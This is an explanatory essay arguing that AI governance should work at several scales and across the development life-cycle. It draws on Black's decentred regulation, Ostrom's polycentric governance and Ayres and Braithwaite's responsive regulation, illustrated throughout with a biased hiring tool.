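# Multi-scalar AI governance across the development life-cycle: why regulation should reach practitioners, communities and industry as well as regulators

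## What the claim says: scales, stages and the meaning of regulation

Multi-scalar AI governance is the view that people should steer artificial intelligence at several scales at once, from the single engineer to the state, and at every stage of an AI system's life, from first idea to withdrawal. Public debate about AI regulation mostly concerns what governments should demand of large companies. Supporters of the multi-scalar view want those demands too, but add that engineers, professional communities, industry bodies and the people AI systems affect also help steer AI, or could, and that a legislature that ignores these groups will miss things.

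Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants. Managers at the vendor decided what a good applicant looks like, contract workers labelled old CVs, engineers used those labels to fit a model that turns a CV into a score, and a recruiter reads the resulting ranking in a hurry. If the tool marks down women who took a career break, any or several of these people may be at fault.

### Regulation and governance

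"Regulation" has an unusually broad sense in this argument. In *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, the legal scholars Black and Murray (2019) define it as "sustained and focused attempts to change the behaviour of others" to address a shared problem or reach a chosen goal. Such attempts usually combine rules or norms with legal or non-legal means of enforcing them. One body may regulate, or many may share the task, which is the starting point of the theory of decentred regulation.

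By this definition, parliaments regulate, and so do insurers that refuse to cover untested products and open-source maintainers who reject undocumented code. An engineer who privately declines to work on weapons does not regulate, because the refusal is not aimed at anyone else's conduct. The same engineer would be regulating as a member of a review board that can hold back a release under written rules.

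Many writers use "regulation" more narrowly. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) reserves it for the formal rules of governments and regulatory bodies, and uses "governance" for the wider set of policies and practices by which organisations manage AI. "Regulation should reach practitioners" sounds like a call for laws about engineers under that definition, but under Black's it could equally mean an enforceable professional code. Some disagreements about whether to "regulate AI" arise partly from these different definitions.

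Governance is broader than regulation on either usage. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, the political scientist Schiff (2026) includes law, voluntary standards, industry norms, the practices of companies and design teams, and even the habits of individuals. Regulation is the part of governance intended to change what others do. The risk of defining both terms so broadly is that a firm with a code of ethics can describe itself as already regulated. Black's definition of regulation does not imply that the attempt succeeds.

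### Scales and stages

A scale is the size of the unit at which governance acts: a person, a community, a firm or industry, or a state or group of states. "Community" can mean a professional community, such as a research field, whose members share a craft and its norms. It can also mean an affected community, whose members bear a system's effects whether or not they use the system or had any say in it.

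Other papers divide the scales differently. *Responsible AI Governance* (2024), a systematic review, sorts proposed solutions into team, organisation, industry, national and international levels. It found 19 solutions at the organisational level, only four of which made clear who should act and at what stage of development. Official texts already imply some division of labour between scales. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), an analysis of supranational AI instruments, found concepts such as risk management and testing at the organisational level, certification and incident reporting at the sector level, and legal rights at the societal level.

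The life-cycle is the series of stages an AI system passes through. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, distinguish nine stages, while Ball and Helliwell use only design, development and deployment. A list of seven stages keeps most of the detail of the nine.

At the *design* stage, leaders decide whether AI would improve on what they do now, and designers turn a business need into a technical task. For the hiring tool, someone decides at this stage that "good applicant" will mean "resembles the people we promoted". In *data collection*, staff or contractors gather, label and clean the examples the model will learn from. In *training*, engineers choose a type of model and a measure of success, and a computer adjusts the model until it scores well on that measure. *Evaluation* combines two jobs that Kuehnert and colleagues keep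 separate: checking that the software runs properly and checking that its accuracy and fairness are good enough for use. At *release*, the developer or a customer makes the model part of a larger process, such as recruitment. During *use and monitoring*, recruiters act on the scores and someone watches for a decline in performance. At *retirement*, someone has to decide to switch the system off and decide what to do with its data.

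Real projects return to earlier stages. Engineers retrain a model after release, and when one firm builds a general-purpose model, every company that adapts it repeats design and evaluation for its own purpose.

Practical help is unevenly spread across these stages. Kuehnert and colleagues sorted 226 tools for responsible AI (questionnaires, code, detailed guides) by the stage each addresses and the people it serves. Most serve designers and developers working on data and models. Few serve organisational leaders, end users or affected communities, and few address the decision to build a system or its deployment. Only 36.3 per cent came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective. The count shows where people who want to act responsibly would find few tools, but it can't show how executives or users behave, and the review left out tools intended for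 governments.

### Neighbouring terms

Multi-level government means tiers of public authority. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* describes global bodies like the UN and the G20, whose frameworks mostly offer guidance, and below them the domestic law and policy of governments. Usage varies, though. *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023) applies "multilevel" to companies and individual citizens as well as governments, which comes close to "multi-scalar".

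The term "multi-stakeholder" describes who takes part in governance discussions, and taking part does not guarantee a share in the decisions. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for telecommunications, takes the multi-stakeholder position that AI governance cannot belong to states alone. But a ministry or company can consult everyone and then decide by itself. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten, in which the main reasons for involving stakeholders were commercial priorities such as customer value and compliance, well ahead of any wish to redistribute power.

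A risk-based rule is stricter when what it covers is more dangerous. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans some uses of AI and keeps a separate list of high-risk ones. Strictness is independent of scale, so a risk-based law could leave all enforcement to one agency and put every duty on one kind of firm.

### Three senses of "reach"

Regulation can reach people by imposing duties on them, by involving them in regulating, or by protecting them. It often reaches the same people in more than one of these ways.

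Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people in Australia who develop AI, seven each from universities, the public sector and private firms. The interviewees were targets of regulation, because statutes, company policies and clients' wishes all bound them. They were also participants in it, because broad instructions left them to settle the details. One remarked that someone is always "telling you what to do, not how to do it". They also had reason to want protection. Interviewees often asked for anonymity to avoid professional repercussions, which suggests that an engineer who reports a flaw might risk them too.

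A firm can occupy all three positions too. It owes duties under data protection law, writes its own codes and joins standards bodies, and may be affected by systems that others built. For example, New York City's AI chatbot encouraged businesses to break the law, as Kuehnert and colleagues note.

So a call for regulation to reach practitioners might mean giving them a right to refuse or a formal role in deciding on release, and need not mean personal fines for programmers. For affected communities, the gap is usually in participation. *Ethical risk for AI* (2025) distinguishes people who can make decisions about a system from those exposed to its risks and those who benefit. People who are exposed but can't decide depend on those who can, and the paper treats that dependence as a separate ethical risk, which it calls domination. Protection from above would reduce the harm to these people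 but leave them just as dependent.

### The argument in four premises

The case for the multi-scalar view runs as follows.

1. Harms arise at different stages of an AI system's life-cycle.
2. At each stage, different people know most about what is going wrong and can act soonest.
3. No single actor has enough knowledge, power and legitimacy to govern every stage alone.
4. Action at one scale fails when the other scales pull against it.

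Therefore, governance should act at several scales and several stages together.

Harms at different stages are easy to document. *Barriers to Regulating AI* (Lee, Orr and colleagues, 2023) describes the exploitation of data workers, which happens before a model is finished. It also describes a Swedish school that was fined under EU data protection law merely for testing facial recognition, because pupils could not freely refuse their own school, and it cites bias in deployed systems that sort job applicants and welfare claimants. Passing a check at one stage doesn't rule out harm at the next, since a model can meet a technical definition of fairness in testing and still treat people unfairly after deployment. The premise would be weaker if nearly all serious harm traced back to one stage, because a single checkpoint before release could then catch it. These examples can't exclude that possibility,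 because they show that harms occur throughout the life-cycle but show little about how much occurs at each stage.

Schiff notes that firms hold trade secrets, details of their data and practical know-how that outsiders lack. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 empirical studies, locates responsible AI in the everyday decisions and trade-offs of the people who build systems inside firms. Knowledge is also split between companies. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises interviews with 27 practitioners, from data labellers to builders of finished products. Their position in the supply chain made it easy to treat questions about a biased dataset or a harmful later use as someone else's responsibility.

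Premise 2 combines knowing and being able to act, but the evidence suggests that people often have one without the other. Orr and Davis found technical experts without authority and clients with authority who did not understand the models. An engineer may be able to fix a fault the same day, but only if a manager allows the time. The premise would be seriously weakened if outside inspectors with full access found faults as early and as reliably as insiders do.

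The claim that no single actor suffices rests on each one lacking something different. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the ability to develop AI spreads quickly to smaller developers whose practices the state will struggle to see. This pessimism about the state suits the paper's proposal for private governance, but it is not obviously wrong. Firms know far more, but Lee and colleagues observe that private rule-makers need not meet the standards of fair procedure and public record-keeping expected of a state. Individual engineers have the knowledge but little of the power. A regulator in a comparably technical field that combined knowledge, power and fair, publicly recorded procedures would be evidence against the claim. Aviation is the obvious candidate, since Schiff counts its safety regime among the most robustly enforced and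 best harmonised. The claim also depends on how much knowledge a regulator needs, and an agency that can demand documents and hire experts may acquire what it lacks.

On conflicts between scales, Black and Murray think it is easy to see why a legal, commercial duty prevails over a firm's voluntary ethical commitment. Deng and colleagues found a milder version of this problem, in which practitioners' awareness rose while training and organisational support lagged behind. Most of this evidence concerns strong scales overriding weak ones. The premise also requires that a well-enforced law fails when engineers or their professional norms are against it, and the evidence bears much less on that. In one counterexample, 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter in 2018 against the company's work on AI for military drones, and the project stopped. Orr and Davis call the case an anomaly, but the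 premise would be weaker if such cases were common.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that one scale is too few. The conclusion also requires that several scales work well together, and that the benefits outweigh the difficulty of coordinating them and the risk that nobody is accountable for the result. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recommends "responsibility maps" and means of redress along the whole chain of actors behind openly shared AI systems. This recommendation makes sense only if dividing the work leaves it unclear who is accountable for it.

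### The rival view

Many people would prefer a simpler system, in which the law is clear, one accountable authority enforces it, and it applies only to firms. Proposals for a single AI regulator that certifies systems after safety testing take this approach.

There are good reasons to regulate only the firm. It controls the system, earns the money, can pay compensation, and already hires, trains and disciplines the engineers. A separate duty on the engineer adds little control and gives the firm someone to blame. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute draws a comparison with Nike, which at first denied responsibility for the sweatshop conditions in which its shoes were made because a subcontractor ran the work. Concentrating authority can also cut costs and make it easier for outsiders to take part, according to research that Schiff reviews, although decentralised institutions may be harder to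 capture and may cope better when something fails.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from practitioners. Those Orr and Davis interviewed considered the law before ethics. One said that the question in practice was always whether a project was legal, with ethics "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". Another said that regulation lets a chief executive take a moral position without having to defend it to shareholders. If practitioners are waiting for the law, clear law may change what they do.

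Defenders of the single authority can accept that harms arise at many stages and that engineers often notice them first. They would hold the firm answerable for every stage it controls and let it organise its own staff. They reject the idea that a regulator must remain ignorant, and they think the failure of voluntary ethics calls for stronger law rather than more scales of governance. Defenders of the multi-scalar approach reply that somebody still has to turn a statute's words into labels, thresholds and tests, and that a duty on the vendor does not give the rejected applicant a voice. Treating liability and participation as separate questions resolves part of this dispute. A legislature could make the firm alone liable for the hiring tool, protect the engineer who objects to it, and give the applicant a right to challenge the score.

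## Regulation without a single centre

In other industries, a single authority often writes clear rules for firms and punishes breaches. Scholars of regulation call this design command and control, and have argued about it for decades. *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (Black, 2002) groups the usual complaints into four kinds of failure. Governments know too little to identify the cause of a problem, design a remedy or recognise a breach. Their instruments, laws backed by penalties, are too crude. Implementation is poor. Motivation is also weak, because firms would rather not comply, and officials may lack the will to regulate in the public interest or may come to serve the industry instead (capture).

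A simple rule can fail in several ways at once. Suppose a legislature bans vendors of hiring software from using an applicant's sex as an input. The vendor deletes that column from its data, but the model still learns from old CVs that the people the company promoted rarely took career breaks, and it continues to mark down women who did. The legislature has misidentified the cause, an inspector who checks the list of inputs finds nothing wrong, and the vendor has no reason to look further. The rule may even make things worse, because without a record of applicants' sex the engineers can no longer measure the gap between men's and women's scores.

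Black admits that many critics of command and control are attacking a straw man, and she leaves open how closely real regulators match that description. Some of the failures also look fixable. In 2019 Black and Murray saw little evidence that existing regulators could properly evaluate the uses of AI in their own fields, but more money and better engineers might change that. A stronger case against a single central regulator has to show that one body could not get everything it needs, however well staffed it was.

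### Black's five notions

Black attempts that stronger case in her decentred analysis, which treats the state as only one possible regulator among many. She assembled the analysis from other scholars' work on law and government, and it rests on five notions.

*Complexity* means that social problems have several interacting causes, which change over time and which people only partly understand. For example, the hiring model might pass a fairness test at the vendor's office but produce a lopsided shortlist a year later with the same software, because the employer has started advertising in different places and its recruiters now read only the top ten names.

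Black uses *fragmentation* to describe how nobody, industry included, has all the knowledge. This goes beyond the old complaint that industry knows things government doesn't. The vendor knows how the model works, the labelling contractor knows how its staff handled doubtful CVs, the employer knows which recruits turned out well, and the rejected applicant knows what she did during the career break. Power is just as fragmented, so even someone who gathered all this knowledge might be unable to act on it.

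*Interdependence* follows, since each party has problems that only others can solve. In *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, Gasser mentions a joint catalogue of AI tools and metrics by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and NIST, the US standards agency. A government that wants to require reliable AI needs someone to work out how to measure reliability, and whoever does that needs developers to provide systems to measure.

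Black uses *ungovernability* to mean only that people and organisations keep pursuing their own purposes whatever a regulator tells them. Gasser notes that large technology companies lobby for AI rules that suit their businesses, so the targets of regulation also try to influence the regulators. Black cites a bleak version of this idea from the legal theorist Gunther Teubner, who argued that using law to steer another part of society may have no effect, wreck that part of society, or wreck the law itself.

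The last notion is that *no clear line separates public from private*. Black and Murray point out that governments use AI to deliver welfare, to police and even to regulate. When a welfare office buys software to flag suspicious claims, a private vendor's design choices help determine which citizens the state investigates. The office is then both a public authority and a customer that should itself be regulated.

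Some of these notions are stronger objections to a single authority than others. Regulators of aircraft and medicines already cope with complex causes and depend on industry for data. Fragmentation is the hardest objection to answer, but a single agency could take complaints from applicants and interview labellers. The examples show that a regulator who talks only to the vendor will miss a lot, but they don't prove Black's stronger claim that no single actor can know enough.

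### Six parts of a regulatory system

Black and Murray later turned the decentred analysis into a framework for designing regulation and diagnosing its failures. They treat a regulatory system as six elements that constantly affect one another.

*Goals and values* are what the system is for. People often state them vaguely, and they conflict. For example, checking a hiring tool for bias means collecting sensitive facts about applicants, which intrudes on their privacy. *Individuals' behaviour* covers everyone whose conduct matters, including the designers of AI as well as its users. Black and Murray complain that policymakers have treated consumers as rational choosers for too long, an assumption that also doesn't fit a recruiter who has one afternoon to read 400 applications.

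*Organisations* need money, expertise and authority suited to their task, and a motive to use them. They also need a way to work together. Black and Murray give the example of finance, where the G20 group of large economies created the Financial Stability Board in response to the financial crisis. The Board sets principles that governments agree to write into regional and national rules, and a monitoring system checks whether they do.

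*Knowledge* includes both technical understanding and regulators' general picture of what they regulate. Black and Murray blame the financial crisis largely on a failure to understand how markets operated, which rule-checking, however diligent, would not have fixed. Policy debates usually concern *tools*: licences, liability, taxes, technical standards, and whether to step in before or after a product reaches the market. Finally, a system needs *trust and legitimacy*, which means that enough of the people it protects and enough of those it regulates must accept its authority.

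The framework is most useful for showing what policy misses when it concentrates on one element. When Black and Murray wrote, policymakers were concentrating on goals and values, which they called ethics. The British government had set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and Black and Murray counted four lawyers and seven philosophers or ethicists in the European Union's expert group on AI. A principle such as "AI should be fair" leaves open whose behaviour must change, who will check, what the checker needs to know and what happens to someone who ignores it. Black and Murray call ethics essential to effective regulation but think it rarely suffices in a highly competitive market.

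Attending only to tools causes problems of its own. Many people propose transparency as a remedy for opaque AI, but a law requiring every system's reasoning to be explicable in advance would in effect ban neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, even where they gave better results. Only some techniques could comply, such as decision trees, which work through a fixed series of questions. Explanations also help only readers who can follow them, and Black and Murray note that disclosure rules have often baffled consumers by putting completeness ahead of clarity. A lawmaker who had thought about knowledge and behaviour first might have asked for test results on the hiring tool and a short notice to applicants.

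The other elements are no more effective alone. A new agency can do little without people who can interpret a model evaluation. Good research into a system's faults changes nothing if nobody has the authority to act on it, and a well-liked consultation can leave every applicant's score unchanged. A campaign to make recruiters more sceptical of rankings might help, but the vendor could still sell the same tool to the next employer.

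Black and Murray say they are not offering a menu of solutions. Two people could carefully consider all six elements and still disagree about whether to set up one agency or many.

### Ostrom's evidence from water, police and forests

Black mainly explains why control from one centre disappoints. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, is usually cited for evidence that several centres can do well. The term "polycentric" came into her field in 1961, when Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used it for American metropolitan areas with many separate public authorities. Critics thought such areas were chaotic. The three men replied that formally independent authorities could work as a system, but only if they took account of one another, made contracts and had some way to settle disputes. Researchers would have to investigate whether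 the authorities in a given city did so.

Elinor Ostrom studied water producers in California who were jointly draining a coastal groundwater basin while seawater seeped in. In the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge small American police departments into large ones, she and her colleagues compared police forces in American cities. They found no large centralised department that did better across their measures than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few bodies ran the crime laboratories and radio communications, so the best arrangement mixed small and large units.

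Ostrom's best-known work concerns common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is unavailable to others. *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (Ostrom, 2009) reports that many groups devised their own solutions at small to medium scale, although the standard theory predicted that users would ruin such resources unless an outside authority stopped them. Of the 25 farmer-run irrigation systems her team analysed, 18 performed well, a higher proportion than among the government-run systems. A comparison of 163 forests found that officially protected ones were no denser than the rest. A related study of 178 groups of forest users found that forests were denser where users did more monitoring.

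Ostrom gave up looking for particular rules that successful groups shared, because the rules varied too much from place to place, and found broader regularities instead. Lasting systems had clear boundaries around the resource and its users. Their rules suited local conditions, and most of the people affected could help change them. The monitors were users or answered to users. Penalties began small and grew with repeated offences, users had a quick and cheap way to settle disputes, and the government recognised the group's right to make rules. Where a resource belonged to a larger system, people governed it in several nested layers. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed more than 100 studies that assessed these regularities, and about two-thirds of the studies supported Ostrom's findings.

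Her research also shows when self-government fails. When people did not know one another and could not communicate, they overused the resource, much as the standard theory predicted. In experiments, letting participants talk often reduced the overuse.

### Does the AI industry meet the conditions?

Gasser regards AI governance as polycentric in Ostrom's sense, with many centres of decision, overlapping responsibilities and no final authority. The centres range from city governments and company standards to the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. Gasser wrote while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, and the laws have changed since, but the general picture still seems accurate. Gasser acknowledges that this is a description, and a field can have many centres while satisfying hardly any of Ostrom's conditions.

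An industry with a few dominant firms does meet some of these conditions. The leading developers know one another, deal with one another repeatedly and have reputations to lose, and a handful of executives can talk to each other far more easily than thousands of fishers can.

The harm from AI often falls on people other than those who cause it. A farmer who takes too much water may find the canal dry next season, so farmers have reason to watch each other. A vendor whose model unfairly rejects job applicants loses little unless a customer, a court or a newspaper notices. The applicants had no part in making the rules and cannot inspect the model. In the cities Ostrom studied, residents who disliked their local services could move to another town, but someone who needs a job can't easily avoid every employer that uses the software. It is also unclear who the rules would cover, since smaller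 developers may never join an agreement made by the leading firms.

So Ostrom's evidence applies fairly directly to an open-source AI project whose maintainers depend on the code they share, or to a hospital whose doctors help set and monitor the rules for its diagnostic software. It gives much less support to a pact among the largest developers, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a breach.

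Ostrom's climate paper fits a worldwide industry more closely. She accepted that no country could solve climate change alone and that everyone is tempted to free ride, benefiting from others' restraint without showing any. She still thought it a mistake to wait for a single global agreement, partly because negotiators had failed for decades to reach an adequate one and partly because efforts at many levels would show what worked. Her reasoning applies to ordinary harms, since a city that tests its own welfare software protects its residents whatever other cities do. It applies less well to the gravest risks. Climate damage builds up from millions of small actions, so partial cooperation still reduces it, but one developer could undo the restraint of all the others by releasing a sufficiently dangerous system.

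### Does describing dispersal justify it?

Someone could accept Black's description and still regret the situation it describes. Many bodies may regulate AI while none is in charge, but perhaps legislators should end that arrangement.

Black doesn't claim that dispersal is itself a benefit. In 2002 she called the question of which values dispersed regulators should respect the least worked-through part of the analysis. Others do argue that dispersal is a benefit. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* credits polycentric systems with at least six advantages over central direction by national governments, among them competition and cooperation between decision-makers. These advantages are real where they occur, but competition can also lower standards, and cooperation among rivals can turn into a cartel, so the general case for dispersal needs conditions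 much like Ostrom's.

The history of the internet suggests that power may not stay dispersed by itself. In Black and Murray's account, enthusiasts in the 1990s believed that online communities would govern themselves and that states had neither the right nor the ability to interfere. Governments mostly held back, passing only occasional laws on matters such as copyright and harmful speech. By about 2010, a few private companies had taken the central role that states had not, regulating much of online life through their platforms' terms of service.

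That history counts against an argument Black had made earlier in answer to theories of capture. She reasoned that no single actor can hope to dominate regulation, because everyone's knowledge is limited and everyone else is autonomous. This may be true of any one company, but a small group of companies came close enough to dominating the internet for Black and Murray to fear the same outcome in AI.

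They want more law, with governments acting early on the structure of the market. They warn that leaving AI to existing regulators could create gaps in some places and conflicting duties in others. Accepting the decentred analysis therefore doesn't commit anyone to a smaller state. The critics are largely right on this objection, because the theory describes how regulation works, and deciding whether to give a particular task to many bodies or to one requires separate evidence.

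### Who answers when everyone regulates?

Suppose a standards body writes a bias test for hiring software, an auditor applies it, the vendor's software passes, the employer relies on the certificate and a public agency accepts the arrangement. The software keeps rejecting women with career breaks, yet everyone involved can show that they did their part. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

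*Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (Black, 2008) takes up this problem. Black notes that it is hard to blame whoever wrote a standard for how somebody else enforced it, or to blame the enforcer for rules it didn't write. She sets out three ways to assign responsibility: one body could answer for the whole arrangement, each body could answer for the whole, or each could answer only for its own role. Under the last option, no body would answer to the applicant in the hiring case, because the fault lies in how the roles fitted together.

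Black's main reply is that a dispersed system has many points of accountability, and that people should look for all of them instead of expecting one minister or agency to answer for everything. She defines accountability as a relationship in which one party explains its conduct to another, whose response makes a practical difference. A standards body can be accountable in this way to its members, to the governments that adopt its standards and to the campaigners who publicise them. These relationships matter to a regulator because they help others judge whether it deserves to be obeyed. A private regulator especially needs others to accept its authority because it has no statute behind it.

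Black distinguishes four kinds of claim about when a regulator deserves acceptance. Constitutional claims concern legality, consistency and fair procedure, so an applicant might say that the standards body should publish its rules and hear complaints. Justice claims concern a regulator's aims, such as equal treatment of women. Democratic claims concern who takes part, and a trade union might object that no workers sat on the committee. Functional claims concern results and expertise, and employers might care mostly about whether the test predicts anything.

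The claims conflict. Firms may trust only a committee of technical experts, while the public may trust only one with a wider membership. The Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that certifies timber, tries to balance the two by dividing its members into social, environmental and economic chambers. ICANN, which manages internet domain names, kept changing its structure to satisfy different critics and, according to research Black cites, ended up with little legitimacy among any of them. One kind of accountability also can't simply replace another, so a clean audit won't satisfy people who complain that nobody consulted them.

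Black also suggests that regulators are less likely to give way to people they don't depend on, who can't put pressure on them and whose demands fit badly with the regulators' existing aims. She offers this as a hypothesis and says that little research exists. Her example was the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from rich countries, which excluded India and China at the time. Rejected job applicants have far less leverage than either country, so a standards body could lose their approval and carry on much as before.

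The reply answers the charge that dispersed regulation is bound to be unaccountable, because it identifies real relationships through which people can demand explanations and changes. The single-regulator model has never been free of the problem either. In the 1930s, American critics were already attacking public agencies for combining the powers of legislature, judge and executive with too little accountability. According to *Calling Regulators to Account* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), the political accountability of regulatory agencies will probably remain contested however well it is designed, because even an official agency shares its responsibilities with many other bodies.

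The reply falls short for the rejected applicant, because five partial explanations from five organisations don't amount to an answer for what happened to her. Black doubts how far anyone can hold a whole system to account, and her 2008 paper neither offers nor claims to offer a general solution.

Legislators can address this without giving all regulation to a single body. *Constitutionalising regulatory governance systems* applies the same kind of framework one level up, to how a constitution creates and regulates regulators. A statute could leave the bias test to the standards body and the inspection to the auditor, and still require one public authority to receive the applicant's complaint, obtain records from everyone in the chain and report on why the arrangement failed her.

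## Combining persuasion, self-regulation and sanctions

If a public authority investigates the rejected applicant's complaint and finds that the vendor broke the law, it must then decide how to respond. It could fine the vendor immediately, or explain the problem and allow a month to repair the model. Most officials used to favour persuasion, while most academics favoured punishment. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed using both, starting with persuasion and getting tougher only if persuasion fails. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* describes this as arguably the most influential model of enforcement in recent years.

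### Scholz's enforcement game

The proposal builds on 1984 work by the political scientist John Scholz, who treated enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In his pollution example, a firm can make an honest effort to cut its sulphur emissions or evade the rules. The agency can overlook technical breaches or insist on every detail.

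| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. So the firm evades, the agency is strict, and both do worse than if they had cooperated.

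If the agency and the firm meet repeatedly, the agency can play tit for tat, staying flexible until the firm evades, then being strict until the firm cooperates again. A firm that keeps evading saves $1 million in the first round but pays $1 million extra in every later one. Ignoring interest, evasion therefore saves money overall only if the firm expects fewer than one further round on average, meaning the chance of another round after each one is below a half. The strategy also depends on the agency noticing the evasion.

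### Why regulators begin with persuasion

Scholz assumes a firm that cares only about money. Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, arrived at the same strategy after interviewing executives and watching inspectors at work, but he found that business people had mixed motives. Two nursing homes that offered little beyond basic care kept residents who could no longer pay, at a substantial loss. Where inspectors never took legal action, for-profit homes still often agreed to expensive improvements because an inspector had convinced them that residents would benefit.

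Threatening people who mean to comply can backfire. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer, Smith, who misreads a rule and claims too large a deduction. If the auditor treats Smith as a cheat, he stops thinking about what he owes and concentrates on winning. If the auditor assumes he made an honest mistake, Smith will probably apologize and pay the unpaid tax.

Persuasion also takes less time than prosecution, because a mining inspectorate that prosecutes everyone will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Friendly inspectors learn more too. In American and Australian nursing homes, Braithwaite's team found that at least one member of staff gave the inspectors a useful tip in almost every inspection they observed. An engineer at the hiring vendor might likewise mention the career-break problem to a visitor who seemed to want it fixed. But people talk partly because they fear being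 punished themselves, so they might stop giving tips if the regulator never punished anyone.

The share of firms that respond to persuasion is harder to establish. Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, concluded that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey, as long as the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. That is one administrator's impression, and AI firms may differ. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, cites a study in which Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson asked business students whether they would commit four types of corporate crime. Among students who held personal moral codes, those codes predicted compliance better than the threat of sanctions did, although the threat also mattered. Intentions stated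 in a questionnaire are weak evidence of what the same people would do with a product launch at stake.

### Why a strong top makes the base work

The enforcement pyramid is a series of increasingly severe regulatory responses. In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, the regulator starts with persuasion and then sends a warning letter. If the firm still refuses to comply, the regulator escalates to a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension and finally permanent revocation of the firm's licence. The responses are drawn as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. The regulator returns to milder responses when the firm reforms.

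Different levels of enforcement suit different reasons for breaking the rules. Persuasion works on people who are willing to comply, and fines work on those who weigh the cost. But some managers don't know how to comply, and Braithwaite thinks this is perhaps the most common reason both persuasion and fines fail. The regulator then has to take away the firm's ability to do harm, for instance by revoking its licence.

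Having many levels of enforcement matters because a single drastic sanction is often useless. A broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a station off the air can't use it for an ordinary breach, and the station knows this. Escalation can also discourage stalling. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showed that a firm may gain by refusing to comply and bargaining for better terms, even where complying immediately would cost less than the penalty. If each refusal brings more inspections and a heavier penalty, that advantage can disappear.

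Ayres and Braithwaite add that the more severe the final sanction, the less often a regulator should need it. Their evidence comes from a study by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite that sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law. One group, which Ayres and Braithwaite call "benign big guns", had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, but rarely or never used them. This pattern fits their theory, but these agencies may instead have been too timid or too close to industry to act, and the data could not show which regulators achieved their goals.

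Some regulators have to bluff because the penalties behind their threats are weak. Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors who threatened prosecution even though it led only to derisory fines. They talked up the humiliation of a court appearance and acted as though escalation were inevitable. Such a bluff wouldn't last long against a large technology company with good lawyers and a reason to test the regulator's powers.

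Ayres and Braithwaite describe a second pyramid for whole industries. The government first lets an industry regulate itself, then requires firms to write rules that a public agency approves and enforces, then imposes its own detailed rules, and finally makes punishment for breaches automatic. The prospect of stricter law gives an industry association a reason to discipline members who ignore its code.

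### Letting outsiders into the room

Close cooperation between a regulator and a firm can turn into capture. In the Australian study, agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they regulated few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and when many inspectors had come from that industry. These conditions make it easier to build trust, but also to do favours. Rotating inspectors or narrowing their discretion reduces the risk of capture, but also makes cooperation harder.

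Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is tripartism, which gives a public-interest group the right to receive all the information the regulator has, to take part in negotiations with the firm, and to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. For the hiring tool, a trade union or an applicants' association might fill this role. The group can be self-interested. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest, for example, that an association of car rental firms might be a suitable watchdog for car quality.

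Most Australian states had adopted something close to tripartism for workplace safety by the early 1990s. A union safety representative could accompany the government inspector, question the findings and pursue enforcement if the inspector failed to act.

One Australian case shows what the right to sue can achieve. As Braithwaite recounts in *Regulatory Theory* (2017), the tobacco industry's institute ran an advertisement claiming that science had not proved passive smoking dangerous. Australia's Trade Practices Commission, whose chairman had been a director of the country's largest tobacco company, negotiated a corrective advertisement that was just as misleading. A federation of consumer groups challenged it in the Federal Court, risking bankruptcy if it had to pay the industry's costs. The court found that the approved advertisement broke the statute the commission enforced, because the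 evidence of danger was clear. By Braithwaite's account, restaurants and workplaces around the world then began to ban smoking for fear of lawsuits. The case is a strong argument for giving outsiders legal standing and for paying their costs, since few groups will risk their survival to sue.

*Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that the theory gives too little weight to the subtle influence of interest groups, and doubts that tripartism or pyramids will make regulation serve the general welfare better. A union might trade the applicants' interests for concessions to its own members. Ayres and Braithwaite expected such problems. They want rival groups to compete for the third-party role, so that members can replace a leader who has grown too friendly with the industry. They also accept that tripartism will fail where the weaker party has neither an organisation nor information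 of its own, and they want public money to pay for technical and legal help.

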